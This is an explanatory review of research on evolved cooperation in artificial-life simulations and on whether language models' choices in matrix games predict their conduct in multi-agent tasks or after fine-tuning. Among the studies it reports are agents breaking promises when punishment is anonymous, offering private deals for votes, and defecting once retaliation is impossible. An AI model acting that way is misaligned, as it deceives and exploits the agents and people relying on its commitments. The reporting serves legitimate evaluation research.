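Cooperation can also evolve as a way to fight outsiders. *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles* (Turchin and Burtsev, 2006) presents a model in which simple neural-network agents compete for food and can attack one another. A blog account of the study, The Panda's Thumb's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), describes a 30 × 30 grid where each agent inherits a ten-digit marker. When agents couldn't see the markers, three strategies evolved: "hawks" that attacked, "doves" that fled, and residents that defended their own cell.

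Visible markers led to cooperation within groups. Some agents left a cell to avoid competing with similar agents for its food. "Ravens" did the same but attacked agents with different markers, so an observer who watched only encounters within a group would have recorded them as peaceful. "Starlings" lived together and jointly attacked intruders, which was possible only if a cell produced enough food for several agents.

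Much larger worlds have not yet produced clear helping. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated more than 60,000 agents with no rewards and no resets. Agents need water, energy and biomass (the material their bodies are made of), and they can kill other agents and eat what remains. In the larger worlds, agents with vision attacked fairly rarely, but about 75 percent of their attacks killed. Blind agents sometimes clustered together, and attacks within these clusters often succeeded. Sighted agents almost never did this, perhaps because they had evolved to avoid each other.

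One population without a compass was nearly extinct after 125,000 steps because agents that wandered inland died there, and their bodies carried biomass out of the water where the others lived. In another run, agents with a compass learned to travel inland, collect the biomass and return. Each did this for its own benefit, but it also put resources back into circulation for everyone.

Newborns in this world appear directly behind their parents, much as in the feeding experiment, so local birth alone isn't enough to produce helping. The agents can give something away only to a newborn, at the moment of birth. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), language-model agents in a similar world have both "share" and "attack" actions.

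Evolved sociability also falls short of helping. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), evolution set how rewarding prey found the sight of other prey and of predators. In two runs, prey evolved a strong attraction to one another and a surprising attraction to predators. The researchers suggest that living in groups may have replaced individual avoidance of predators. A prey animal that joins a group for its own safety gives up nothing for the others, so this would not meet Hamilton's definition of helping.

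### Is the physics a payoff matrix in disguise?

A skeptic could say that these worlds do have a payoff matrix, which the designers wrote in units of energy. For example, feeding transfers 20 units and producing a child uses 30. If energy becomes offspring, those numbers determine which behaviors spread.

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, make the table explicit. Their world contains 16,384 programs that start as 32 random bytes of machine code. The simulator pairs them up, gives each 24 units of energy, and charges 1 unit per instruction. A program reproduces by overwriting its partner with a copy of itself, which takes an efficient program 11 instructions. A "steal" instruction takes energy from the partner, but 20 percent of it is lost on the way. If a theft takes 10 units, each program's gain in energy is:

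| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Program doesn't steal** | 13 | 3 |
| **Program steals** | 21 | 11 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the programs can't remember past partners. In the matrix games, stealing should take over under these conditions if partners meet at random. Yet it stayed rare as the programs evolved. Jha and colleagues argue that this is because energy also determines how fast a program runs. Two thieves drain their shared supply and slow down, while programs that don't steal build up reserves. In one recorded case, such a program used its speed to stop a thief partway through and overwrite it.

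To isolate the cause, the researchers built a simpler model with fixed cooperators and defectors. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2 units and mutual defection loses each 0.5, while a defector takes 3.5 from an encounter that costs a cooperator 2. They kept these payoffs and changed only the order of events:

| Order of events | Winner |
|---|---|
| Players interact, then energy decides who gets to copy itself | Defectors |
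| Energy decides who will copy itself, then players interact, then copying happens | Cooperators |
| Energy decides who copies itself, copying happens, then players interact | Cooperators |

When energy is counted after the interaction, a defector can use the energy it just took to win the right to reproduce. If the winner is decided before the interaction, stolen energy comes too late to help in that encounter. In the last version, copying makes the two players identical before they interact, so cooperators always meet cooperators.

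The table of energy payoffs therefore doesn't determine the outcome, and the simple form of the skeptic's objection fails. In the feeding world, a table would also have to list the value of a meal for every level of hunger and every arrangement of neighbors, and those values would change as the population evolved.

The objection is stronger if it concerns the designers' choices in general. Jha and colleagues chose to make theft waste energy, and they also chose what would count as cooperation. Their cooperators don't steal, but they still reproduce by erasing their partners. The suppression of theft also had limits. In tests that varied the amount and efficiency of stealing, thieves averaged about 8 to 31 percent of the population, depending on the amount. When some places received far more energy than others, randomly mixed populations ended up with simple programs and little energy, and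 only populations in which programs interacted with their neighbors did well.

Designers also decide which kinds of help are possible. Agents fed their children in a world with a feed action, but not in Polyworld or the world of Bejjani and colleagues, neither of which had that action. Tierra is the main exception, since its social programs cooperated using instructions that Ray had included for other purposes. Adding a feed action to a world with 60,000 agents, predators and local birth would show whether parental care still evolves when it is one possibility among many, and whether it extends to unrelated agents.

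## Do language models' choices in matrix games predict how they cooperate in longer tasks?

Any tendency language models have to cooperate comes from the human writing they learn to predict and from later training as helpful assistants, not from evolution in games. Researchers still have them play matrix games, and some use a model's cooperation rate or average contribution as a score to forecast how it will work with other agents. The same inference from a small setting to a large one failed for many evolved strategies. For the forecast to be reliable, the score must stay about the same when only unimportant details of the game change, and it must correlate with conduct in longer tasks.

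### The same game in different units

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimize. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received no penalty and its partner received 10. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by one of ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged. They also wrote the prompt in five languages and told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

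The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten scales. The last two columns show how many percentage points more the models cooperated when told to be cooperative than when told to be selfish. The first covers the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeds 1, and the second covers the other eight.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Effect of "cooperative", small penalties | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
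|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Changing only the units moved Grok from the lowest cooperation rate of any model at any scale to the highest. The models' rates often moved in opposite directions, so the average across all five varies by only 15 points and describes none of them well.

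Telling the models to be cooperative made all of them cooperate less when the penalties were small, and two of them did so at every penalty size. A model told to be cooperative during an interrogation might take this to mean cooperating with the police, but that wouldn't explain why the effect reverses in the other models as the penalties grow. Han and colleagues don't identify the cause.

Within each model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others. Part of this difference may come from wording, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told players to maximize a reward.

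### Paying when it cannot help

A model might have good reason to treat small and large sums differently, even if game theory implies it shouldn't. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for contributions that no attitude to risk could justify.

In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability p. The pool pays nothing back. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, and if everyone contributes an equal share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group than contributing nothing only when p is above one half.

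Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Human groups in the original experiment with these rules reached the target in half of their games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent. A very cautious player might pay even at 10 percent, so the clearer test is a risk of zero, where contributing costs the player money and helps nobody. The table gives the average number of units that each model contributed at zero risk when it played with copies of itself:

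| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, only own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target. Removing such phrases made little difference. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered stopped most of the contributions at zero risk, so those models could respond to the lack of risk when given a goal. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly gave more at 90 percent risk (20 units) than at 10 percent (8 units).

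The researchers also had each model play with five scripted partners who never contributed. One player can give at most 40 units, so the target was out of reach and every contribution was a loss. A model that doesn't know its partners will never contribute might reasonably give a little at first to see whether they join in. But if it gives 2 units a round, it can work out after round six that the group can't reach the target, because the pool holds 12 units and four more rounds of maximum contributions from all six players would bring it only to 108.

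Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 8 units on average, and almost nothing after the target was out of reach. Qwen3-235B gave 30, including 12 after that point, and Grok 4.20 gave 31, including 11. Grok also kept contributing after partners who gave the maximum had met the target without its help. Arithmetic errors may explain some of these contributions, because the prompt listed everyone's past contributions but not the running total.

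In separate calls, the researchers asked the models whether contributing the equal share and reaching the target earned more on average than contributing nothing and missing it. Three models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk rose, but their contributions barely changed. Those models' answers about the game therefore poorly predict how they play it.

Rewording also affected some models far more than others. Grok's average contribution fell from 35 units to 21 under one paraphrase. Qwen's rose from 18 to 35 when the researchers deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, while Claude Haiku's and Gemini's contributions hardly changed.

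### New versions of a model

A model's score may also be a poor guide to how the developer's next version will behave. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Gemini models, it rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

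The most and least cooperative models are not strictly comparable. Sixteen models played one another as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, but nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. The trends at OpenAI and Google are more reliable because the small models in them all faced the same opponents. A company that chose GPT-4o Mini for its cooperativeness would have got a less cooperative model by upgrading.

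### Matching averages, different individuals

Two populations can also have similar cooperation rates for different reasons. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large experiment in which people had played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors in a network, but replaced the people with copies of a language model. In one network, each of 625 players had four neighbors. Mutual cooperation paid 7 points, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and every other outcome paid nothing. The researchers called the options green and brown to make the model less likely to recognize the game.

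In both populations, cooperation fell early and then leveled off. People cooperated 37 percent of the time and the model's copies 29 percent. This rough match is partly a result of selection, because the researchers tried nine models, which cooperated at very different rates, and continued with the one closest to the human data.

The copies matched people less well at the individual level. People's individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for the copies. Among players who had just defected, the copies' chance of cooperating moved in the opposite direction from people's as more of their neighbors cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the copies with players who chose at random brought the spread closer to people's in some networks but did not correct the response to neighbors. A group average measured in one network is therefore weak evidence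 of what the same group would do if a few neighbors changed their behavior.

### From six games to a team of scientists

The most direct test of forecasting comes from Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They scored 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on six games and then had the same models work in teams on data analysis. The models had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion network weights. In the default setup, ten copies of one model played in two groups of five:

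- **Weakest link.** Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus its own. If all choose 10, each earns 10, but a single 0 costs everyone else 10.
- **Common pool.** Each player takes up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. What is left triples and is shared equally. If nobody takes anything, each gets 30, and if everyone takes 10, each gets 10.
- **Common pool with sanctions.** After taking tokens, players can pay 1 to cost a member of their own group 2.
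- **Collective risk.** Players contribute over ten rounds, and if the total is below 100, they lose their savings with 50 percent probability.
- **O-ring production.** Players withdraw up to 10 units each from a shared pool to do their part of a job, and one weak contribution can ruin the whole product.
- **Public goods.** Each player divides 10 tokens between itself, its group and everyone.

A model's cooperative profile is its average choice in each game. The models reached or came close to the best joint outcome 64 percent of the time in the weakest-link game, but only 0.5 percent in the common pool game and 2.4 percent in the public goods game.

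For the longer task, four teams of two or three copies worked in sequence to prepare a dataset, model it, evaluate the results and write a report. The datasets covered animal populations, faulty sensors, medical markers and mapping. They were synthetic, so the researchers knew the right answers. Agents could run code, read other teams' files and ask another team to redo its work. They all shared one budget of between 50 cents and 10 dollars, and every word they read or wrote used some of it. If the money ran out, the report stayed unfinished.

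The researchers ran 17,388 of these projects. Another language model graded each report for accuracy, quality and completeness, all between 0 and 1. They then estimated how each game score related to the grades while holding other things constant, including three ability tests (of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions), model size, and whether the model reasons at length before answering. The table shows the change in each grade, in percentage points, that goes with a game score one standard deviation higher:

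| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: effort | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
| Common pool: amount taken | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 (may be chance) |
| Common pool with sanctions: amount taken | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
| Collective risk: contribution | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| O-ring: amount withdrawn | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
| Public goods: given to own group | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |

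The table supports only part of the abstract's claim that models which coordinate well and invest in team production write better reports on all three measures. Only the O-ring score is related to all three measures in the same direction. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate reports, but the reports were worse and less complete. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game finished less of the work.

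### What the association rests on

The O-ring score is also hard to interpret as a measure of cooperation. A player's quality is the amount it withdraws divided by 10. Each group's output is 1,000 times the fraction of the 200-unit pool that remains, times the product of its members' qualities. Both groups must reach 50 for anyone to be paid, and each player then earns 20 minus its withdrawal. If all ten players withdraw 6, each group produces 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵, or about 54, and everyone earns 14. If all withdraw 5, each group produces about 23 and everyone loses 5. If all withdraw 10, both groups reach 50 but each player earns only 10.

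Withdrawing more is therefore cooperative up to 6 units and wasteful beyond that, so a high average could come from a model that does its part or from one that withdraws too much. If it mostly reflects excessive withdrawals, the game measured thrift. The result would then make sense, because teams that use up a shared budget leave reports unfinished, and the effect is largest for completeness.

The separate regression weights on the two common-pool scores probably mean little. The scores measure the same choice with and without sanctions, and a regression often gives large opposite weights to two predictors that are nearly the same. A model one standard deviation higher on both scores would be only about 13 points higher on quality.

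The reported uncertainty ranges are likely too narrow as well. A model's game scores are the same in every project, so thousands of projects still provide only 41 independent cases, and the analysis uses 11 measures of each. The prediction equation has no error term for each model, so repeated projects by one model count as independent evidence. A stricter test would fit the equation to some of the models and use it to predict results for the rest.

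A more direct test of transfer was to prompt agents to think about what others believed and wanted. This brought them closer to the best joint outcome in the games. In the science task, the same kind of prompt raised completeness by 2 points but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

The science task contained little conflict of interest. Agents shared a budget, but none of them earned anything by using more than its share. Each project also used copies of one model, and mixed groups can behave very differently. In the collective-risk game, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of them with Qwen3-235B, which tends to stop contributing in the last round, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

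The games do run faster. All six take a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single science project. But 10.4 minutes is also short for a "longer" task.

### Moral stakes and the threat of elimination

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoralSim, which sets the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game in stories where defecting is wrong. In these stories, two partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully, two AI companies can violate their users' privacy, or two manufacturers can sell a harmful cleaner. The opponent always cooperated or always defected. In some runs, the simulation ended early if a player's payoff fell too low.

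All nine models cooperated more with a moral story than without one, though by very different amounts:

| Model | Cooperation without a moral story | Cooperation with a moral story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
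| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 8% |

Most models cooperated most when defecting would cheat their partner and least when it would violate the privacy of people outside the game. The threat of elimination lowered cooperation in every model, but GPT-4o still sometimes cooperated at its own expense. When survival was at stake, GPT-4o always earned enough to continue in games without a moral story, but only 54 percent of the time in games with one.

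Paraphrasing the prompts changed cooperation by less than 2 points on average in the two models that Backmann and colleagues checked, much less than changing the story did.

### Messages, managers and pay

Real teams also talk and have people in charge. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds messages and a manager to a public goods game for five agents. Each agent gets 20 tokens per round, and every token it contributes returns 0.32 to each member of the group. The researchers counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a cooperation rate of 100 percent in the game without messages or a manager, even though it gave only half its tokens.

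When playing only with copies of itself, Grok 3 cooperated in 16 percent of decisions without a manager and in all of them once a manager could punish or reward players. Qwen Plus went from zero to between 56 and 76 percent, depending on how the manager was chosen, but it kept breaking promises about how much it would give. With four other models and an elected manager, Qwen cooperated every time, which its initial score of zero would not have predicted.

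Messages increased cooperation when agents could send them publicly. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 55.5 percent of decisions without messages, 99.5 percent when agents could send both public and private messages, and 31.5 percent when they could send only private ones.

Gemini, DeepSeek V3 and Grok offered private deals, such as rewards in exchange for votes, only when the manager was paid a salary of 5 tokens a round. Claude offered such deals without the salary and made somewhat more of them with it, while GPT-4o made none in either case. GPT-4o and Grok kept their promises when punishment was open, but broke 2.4 and 4.3 percent of them, respectively, when it was anonymous.

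These last differences are small, and each setup had only five trials. Gemini's baseline cooperation rate, with no messages and no manager, was 96 percent in one experiment and 55.5 percent in another. The increases for Grok and Qwen are much larger than that gap, but a difference of a few points could easily be noise.

### Which arrangements sustain cooperation

If the surroundings matter this much, designing them well may be more useful than looking for a cooperative model. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several arrangements across four social dilemmas, using six models told to maximize their own points. In the plain games, played once, the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

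A contract can make cooperation the better choice for a selfish player. In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. If both players agree that a lone defector must give its partner 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the partner does.

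A mediator, a third party that players can ask to choose for them, works in a similar way. Its published rule might be to cooperate if both players delegate to it and defect otherwise. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the partner delegates too. The models themselves had to propose the contracts and mediators and vote on them.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. They would score 0 percent if everyone defected and 100 percent if everyone cooperated. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

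| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection for high earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner, 80% chance of another round | 59% | 99% |
| New partner each round, with a record of its past moves | 32% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Giving players a longer record that included how their partner's earlier partners had behaved reduced the gain from 32 to 23 percent. Cooperation based on repetition was therefore much weaker once partners kept changing, as they often would in an open setting.

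How much a model cooperated in the plain games poorly predicted how well it did under these arrangements. GPT-4o, the most cooperative at first, earned the least when a mediator was available. It sometimes recognized that delegating to the mediator was the best move but then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

Selection helped because the arrangements had made cooperation profitable, and without them it can do harm. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to write either selfish or public-spirited strategies as computer code, then ran the strategies in groups of up to 256. When simulated users copied whichever combination of model and instruction earned more, larger groups ended up mostly selfish and poor.

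Willis and colleagues also give a real-world example of programs that overloaded small code-hosting websites while collecting training data for language models, taking some of the sites offline. Nobody had scored those programs in a game beforehand, so we can't tell whether a score would have predicted the overload. Standard benchmarks also provide few ways to check such predictions. Of the hundreds on three popular leaderboards in April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues counted only two as tests of multi-agent settings.

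### Ranking models and predicting one of them

A matrix game that correctly ranks two models by how cooperative they are is enough for a buyer who wants the more cooperative one. But it can still mislead someone about to put one of the models in charge of a shared budget, who needs to know what that model will do when keeping an agreement puts it at a disadvantage.

In MoralSim, the nine models rank in almost the same order with and without a moral story (the rank correlation is about 0.91). But the plain game didn't predict how much GPT-4o and o3-mini would change. Both scored 20.1 percent without the story, and with it they cooperated 68 and 47 percent of the time, respectively.

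Even the ranking of models can change between settings. Grok moved from last to first because the units changed, and Grok 3's low score in the public goods game disappeared when a manager was added. A ranking is most likely to hold when the new setting shifts all the models in the same direction.

In Affonso's ten-round games, models that cooperated for most of the match differed widely in how much they cooperated in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth round. Claude ranked above Gemini throughout, so the overall scores put the two models in the right order, but those scores could not be used to tell that Gemini would stop cooperating completely.

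In the last-round test of the three agents, Gemini would count as the self-interested maximizer, while Claude could be either the joint maximizer or the copier. Affonso notes that Claude's written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit up to the end, and suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, or may not apply the reasoning that leads others to defect. Running Claude in the collective-risk game at zero risk would help tell whether it is a joint maximizer or a copier, since an agent that cares about joint outcomes has no reason to contribute there.

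A test has to include a pressure to predict how models behave under it. Kumar and colleagues' games can cheaply screen many models for work like the science projects in their study. But the games didn't include a threat of elimination or a paid position of power, both of which changed models' behavior elsewhere.

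## Does training a language model to cooperate in games change its conduct elsewhere?

The models in the previous section had no special training on the games they played. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on a game, which means slightly adjusting the weights of an already trained model, and then test it somewhere else. This is the closest that work on language models comes to testing an evolved strategy outside its game. The model can learn to reproduce example answers, as in supervised fine-tuning, or be rewarded for its own moves, as in reinforcement learning.

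When Caiata and colleagues trained small models to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, the preference for defecting carried over to similar games. Other researchers have tried to make cooperation carry over instead.

### One prisoner's dilemma, two rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a model with 2 billion weights on one repeated prisoner's dilemma. They rewarded it for following a moral principle rather than for its own points. One version comes from duty-based ethics and penalizes a single kind of act:

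reward = −ξ if the model defects after its partner cooperated, and 0 otherwise

Here ξ is the size of the penalty. The other version comes from utilitarianism and adds up what both players earn:

reward = model's payoff + partner's payoff

The duty-based reward determines only two of the four entries in a memory-one strategy, requiring cooperation when the partner has just cooperated. It leaves the response to defection open, so tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both earn the maximum reward of 0.

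The joint reward covers every situation, but only within one game. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperating always maximizes the pair's total, so a model that has learned to pick the cooperative action receives the same reward as one that has learned to compare totals.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other matrix games with renamed actions. The rule "do not defect against a cooperator" carried over. The model trained on the joint reward almost always cooperated, even where this lowered the joint payoff. A model that had learned to maximize the joint payoff would have switched to defecting in those cases, as the joint maximizer did in the three-agent example.

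The success of the duty-based reward is easier to explain, because its rule refers to kinds of action and never to payoffs, so a model can follow it in a new game without working out what would be best there. The results with new action names show that the model had learned more than a preference for particular words. But when the researchers kept the original names and swapped their meanings, the model's behavior changed, which suggests that training had attached part of the preference to the names.

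*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games were too similar, and the training too long, to prove that the model had generalized a moral principle. This objection seems fair for the duty-based result but is weaker for the joint-reward model's failure, because a model that can't apply its objective in a similar game is unlikely to apply it in a very different one.

### Teaching an economic preference

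Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised fine-tuning on OpenAI's GPT-4o and varied the payoffs. Their training game was a sequential prisoner's dilemma, played once, where one player moves and the other sees that move before answering. They wrote 400 worked examples for each of two models, with different payoffs each time. Each example reasons step by step to the action that maximizes

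U = (1 − κ) × (own expected payoff) + κ × (own payoff if the partner used the same strategy)

The self-interested model has κ = 0. The moral model has κ = 0.5, so half the weight in its utility function is on the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does, an idea that goes back to Kant.

The moral model responded to payoffs within this game. In five of six test versions, it always answered cooperation with cooperation. The sixth had T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10. In that version, each player gets 45 if both cooperate, but averages (10 + 90)/2 = 50 if both cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second, with each equally likely to move first. A Kantian would therefore want everyone to defect in reply, and the model answered cooperation with cooperation only 32 percent of the time.

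The self-interested model was less consistent. It never cooperated as second mover in the prisoner's dilemma, but it returned money 55 percent of the time in the trust game. The second player faces the same decision in both games, described differently, since in the trust game returning part of the investment earns R and keeping everything earns T.

The model also cooperated every time it moved first, even though defecting was the better choice by its own estimates. In the version with R = 45, it put the chance of a cooperative reply at 50 percent if it cooperated and 47 percent if it defected, so the expected payoff was 27.5 points for cooperating and about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect this came from the training data, which contained many payoff tables where cooperating first was the best choice. The model seems to have learned the answer that was usually right, along with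 some of the reasoning.

The researchers next tested both models in two settings very different from the training game. In one, which posed dilemmas about self-driving cars, both models preferred a car that saves more lives. The self-interested model became less willing to buy one when its own family would be at risk, while the moral model's answers stayed the same whoever was in the car.

The other setting was a market in which two sellers set prices repeatedly. The benchmark is the competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone. The two prompts nudged the models toward colluding or toward competing:

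| Model | Prompt that encourages collusion | Prompt that stresses competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | Close to the monopoly price | Slightly above the competitive price |
| Self-interested model | Moderately above the competitive price | At the competitive price |
| Moral model | Above the competitive price, but the lowest of the three | Well below the competitive price |

The moral model's low prices would be best for customers, but its formula should push prices up. The formula gives weight to what a seller would earn if its rival charged the same price, and those earnings are highest at the monopoly price. So the model did not carry the formula over from the prisoner's dilemma to the market. A general association between being moral and not overcharging people would fit the result better, and GPT-4o could have had that association before the training.

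### Games without words

The experiments of Tennant and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues test models on tasks that still resemble games or moral dilemmas. *Pedagogical Games*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests transfer to less similar tasks. The researchers fine-tuned language models with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games that contained no moral language. When they then placed the models in interactive environments unrelated to those games in subject matter, harmful actions fell by up to 35 percent.

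That figure is the best result, not the typical one. The reduction appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, and only when the game's complexity matched the model's ability. Training on pairwise reciprocity games, which include the iterated prisoner's dilemma, did not produce it.

The failure of the pairwise games matters for anyone hoping to reuse decades of work on tit-for-tat. These games may have failed because a player in a two-person game can do well by answering its partner's last move, and most situations outside such games have no last move to answer. A contribution to a common pot affects several people at once and can't be directed at any one of them. Learning to give up a little for a group may be more useful in an unfamiliar environment. This is only a guess, and testing it would require varying the number of players while holding everything else fixed.

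A second possibility is that training on games makes a model more capable in general, and so less likely to do damage by accident. In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning on matrix games. Its average score on four general benchmarks, which cover knowledge, writing and social reasoning, rose from 53.4 to 55.0 percent. Adding mathematics problems, tic-tac-toe and a social deduction game to the training raised the score to 57.4 percent. These gains are in skill, and Lyu and colleagues did not measure cooperation.

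Skill alone can't easily explain the result in *Pedagogical Games*, because the pairwise games should then have helped too. A cleaner test would be to train one model on the public goods games with the moral reward and another on the same games with its own points as the reward, then compare their harmful actions.

### From team votes to a trading world

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained a model to argue for cooperation. Their training game, the Red-Black Game, is a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, teammates take turns discussing what to do, then vote. If both teams choose black, each gains 3 points, and if both choose red, each loses 3. A team that chooses red against black gains 6 while the other loses 6. Payoffs are multiplied by 3 in round 5, by 5 in round 8 and by 10 in round 10, so the temptation to choose red grows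 toward the end.

The training examples came from a larger model, Kimi-K2, which played 10,000 games against nine kinds of opponent. The stories around the games varied, from sharing vaccines to publishing AI safety research. The researchers kept examples in which the model chose to cooperate and defended this on principle, whatever the other team had done. They removed examples with reasoning that was retaliatory or considered only outcomes, then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on the rest.

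In three stories that the model had not trained on, a team of five unmodified copies cooperated in 24.8 percent of rounds. Replacing one of them with the fine-tuned copy raised this to 62.2 percent, and replacing all five raised it to 95.6 percent. Five copies fine-tuned on general reasoning problems instead reached 31 percent, so the content of the examples made the difference. The arguments also mattered, and cooperation fell to 38 percent when the one fine-tuned agent on a team could announce its vote but not give reasons.

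The larger test used Sugarscape, a simulated world in which 100 agents move around a grid collecting sugar and spice. Every agent needs both to survive, but half of them use up sugar quickly and the other half spice, so they have to trade. After two agents agree on an exchange, each can still break the deal and keep its goods. The researchers ran one population on the fine-tuned model and another on the original, with no further training. They gave every agent in both the same prompt, which cast it as a self-interested exploiter:

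| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Deaths from old age rather than starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average life span in time steps | 44.3 | 72.4 |
| Average wealth at death | 47.5 | 144.6 |

The change in behavior is very large, and it persisted when the setting changed from team debates to private bargaining. But all 100 agents in each population shared one set of weights, so the fine-tuned agents dealt only with copies of themselves. Under those conditions, an agent that trades honestly with everybody would look the same as one that trades honestly only with the trustworthy. The simulated robots that readily helped their clones had a similar advantage.

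The agents also acted against a prompt telling them to be selfish. Hsing and colleagues interpret this as a disposition that reshapes beliefs, noting that the agents' self-ratings shifted toward cooperation. But the shift was 0.046 on a scale from −1 to 1, starting from −0.8, so the agents still rated themselves as strongly selfish while trading honestly. That looks more like a change in habits than a change in goals. It is unclear how much of the effect in Sugarscape arose because fine-tuning weakened the model's attention to its prompt, since the model fine-tuned on general reasoning was tested only in the Red-Black Game.

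When the researchers placed fine-tuned agents among unmodified agents with neutral starting beliefs, 76 to 83 percent of encounters between the two kinds ended in a trade, compared with 35 percent in an all-neutral population. The fine-tuned agents were also prompted with altruistic starting beliefs, so the higher trade rate can't be attributed to the training alone.

The unmodified agents learned to trade with one another only when fine-tuned agents made up half of the population. Late in those runs, 55 percent of encounters between unmodified agents succeeded, compared with 18 percent when there were no fine-tuned agents and 10 percent when fine-tuned agents made up 20 percent of the population.

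The same method can spread defection. Hsing and colleagues fine-tuned another agent on arguments for defecting and placed it among unmodified copies of Llama-3.1-8B, and cooperation fell from 62 to 13 percent.

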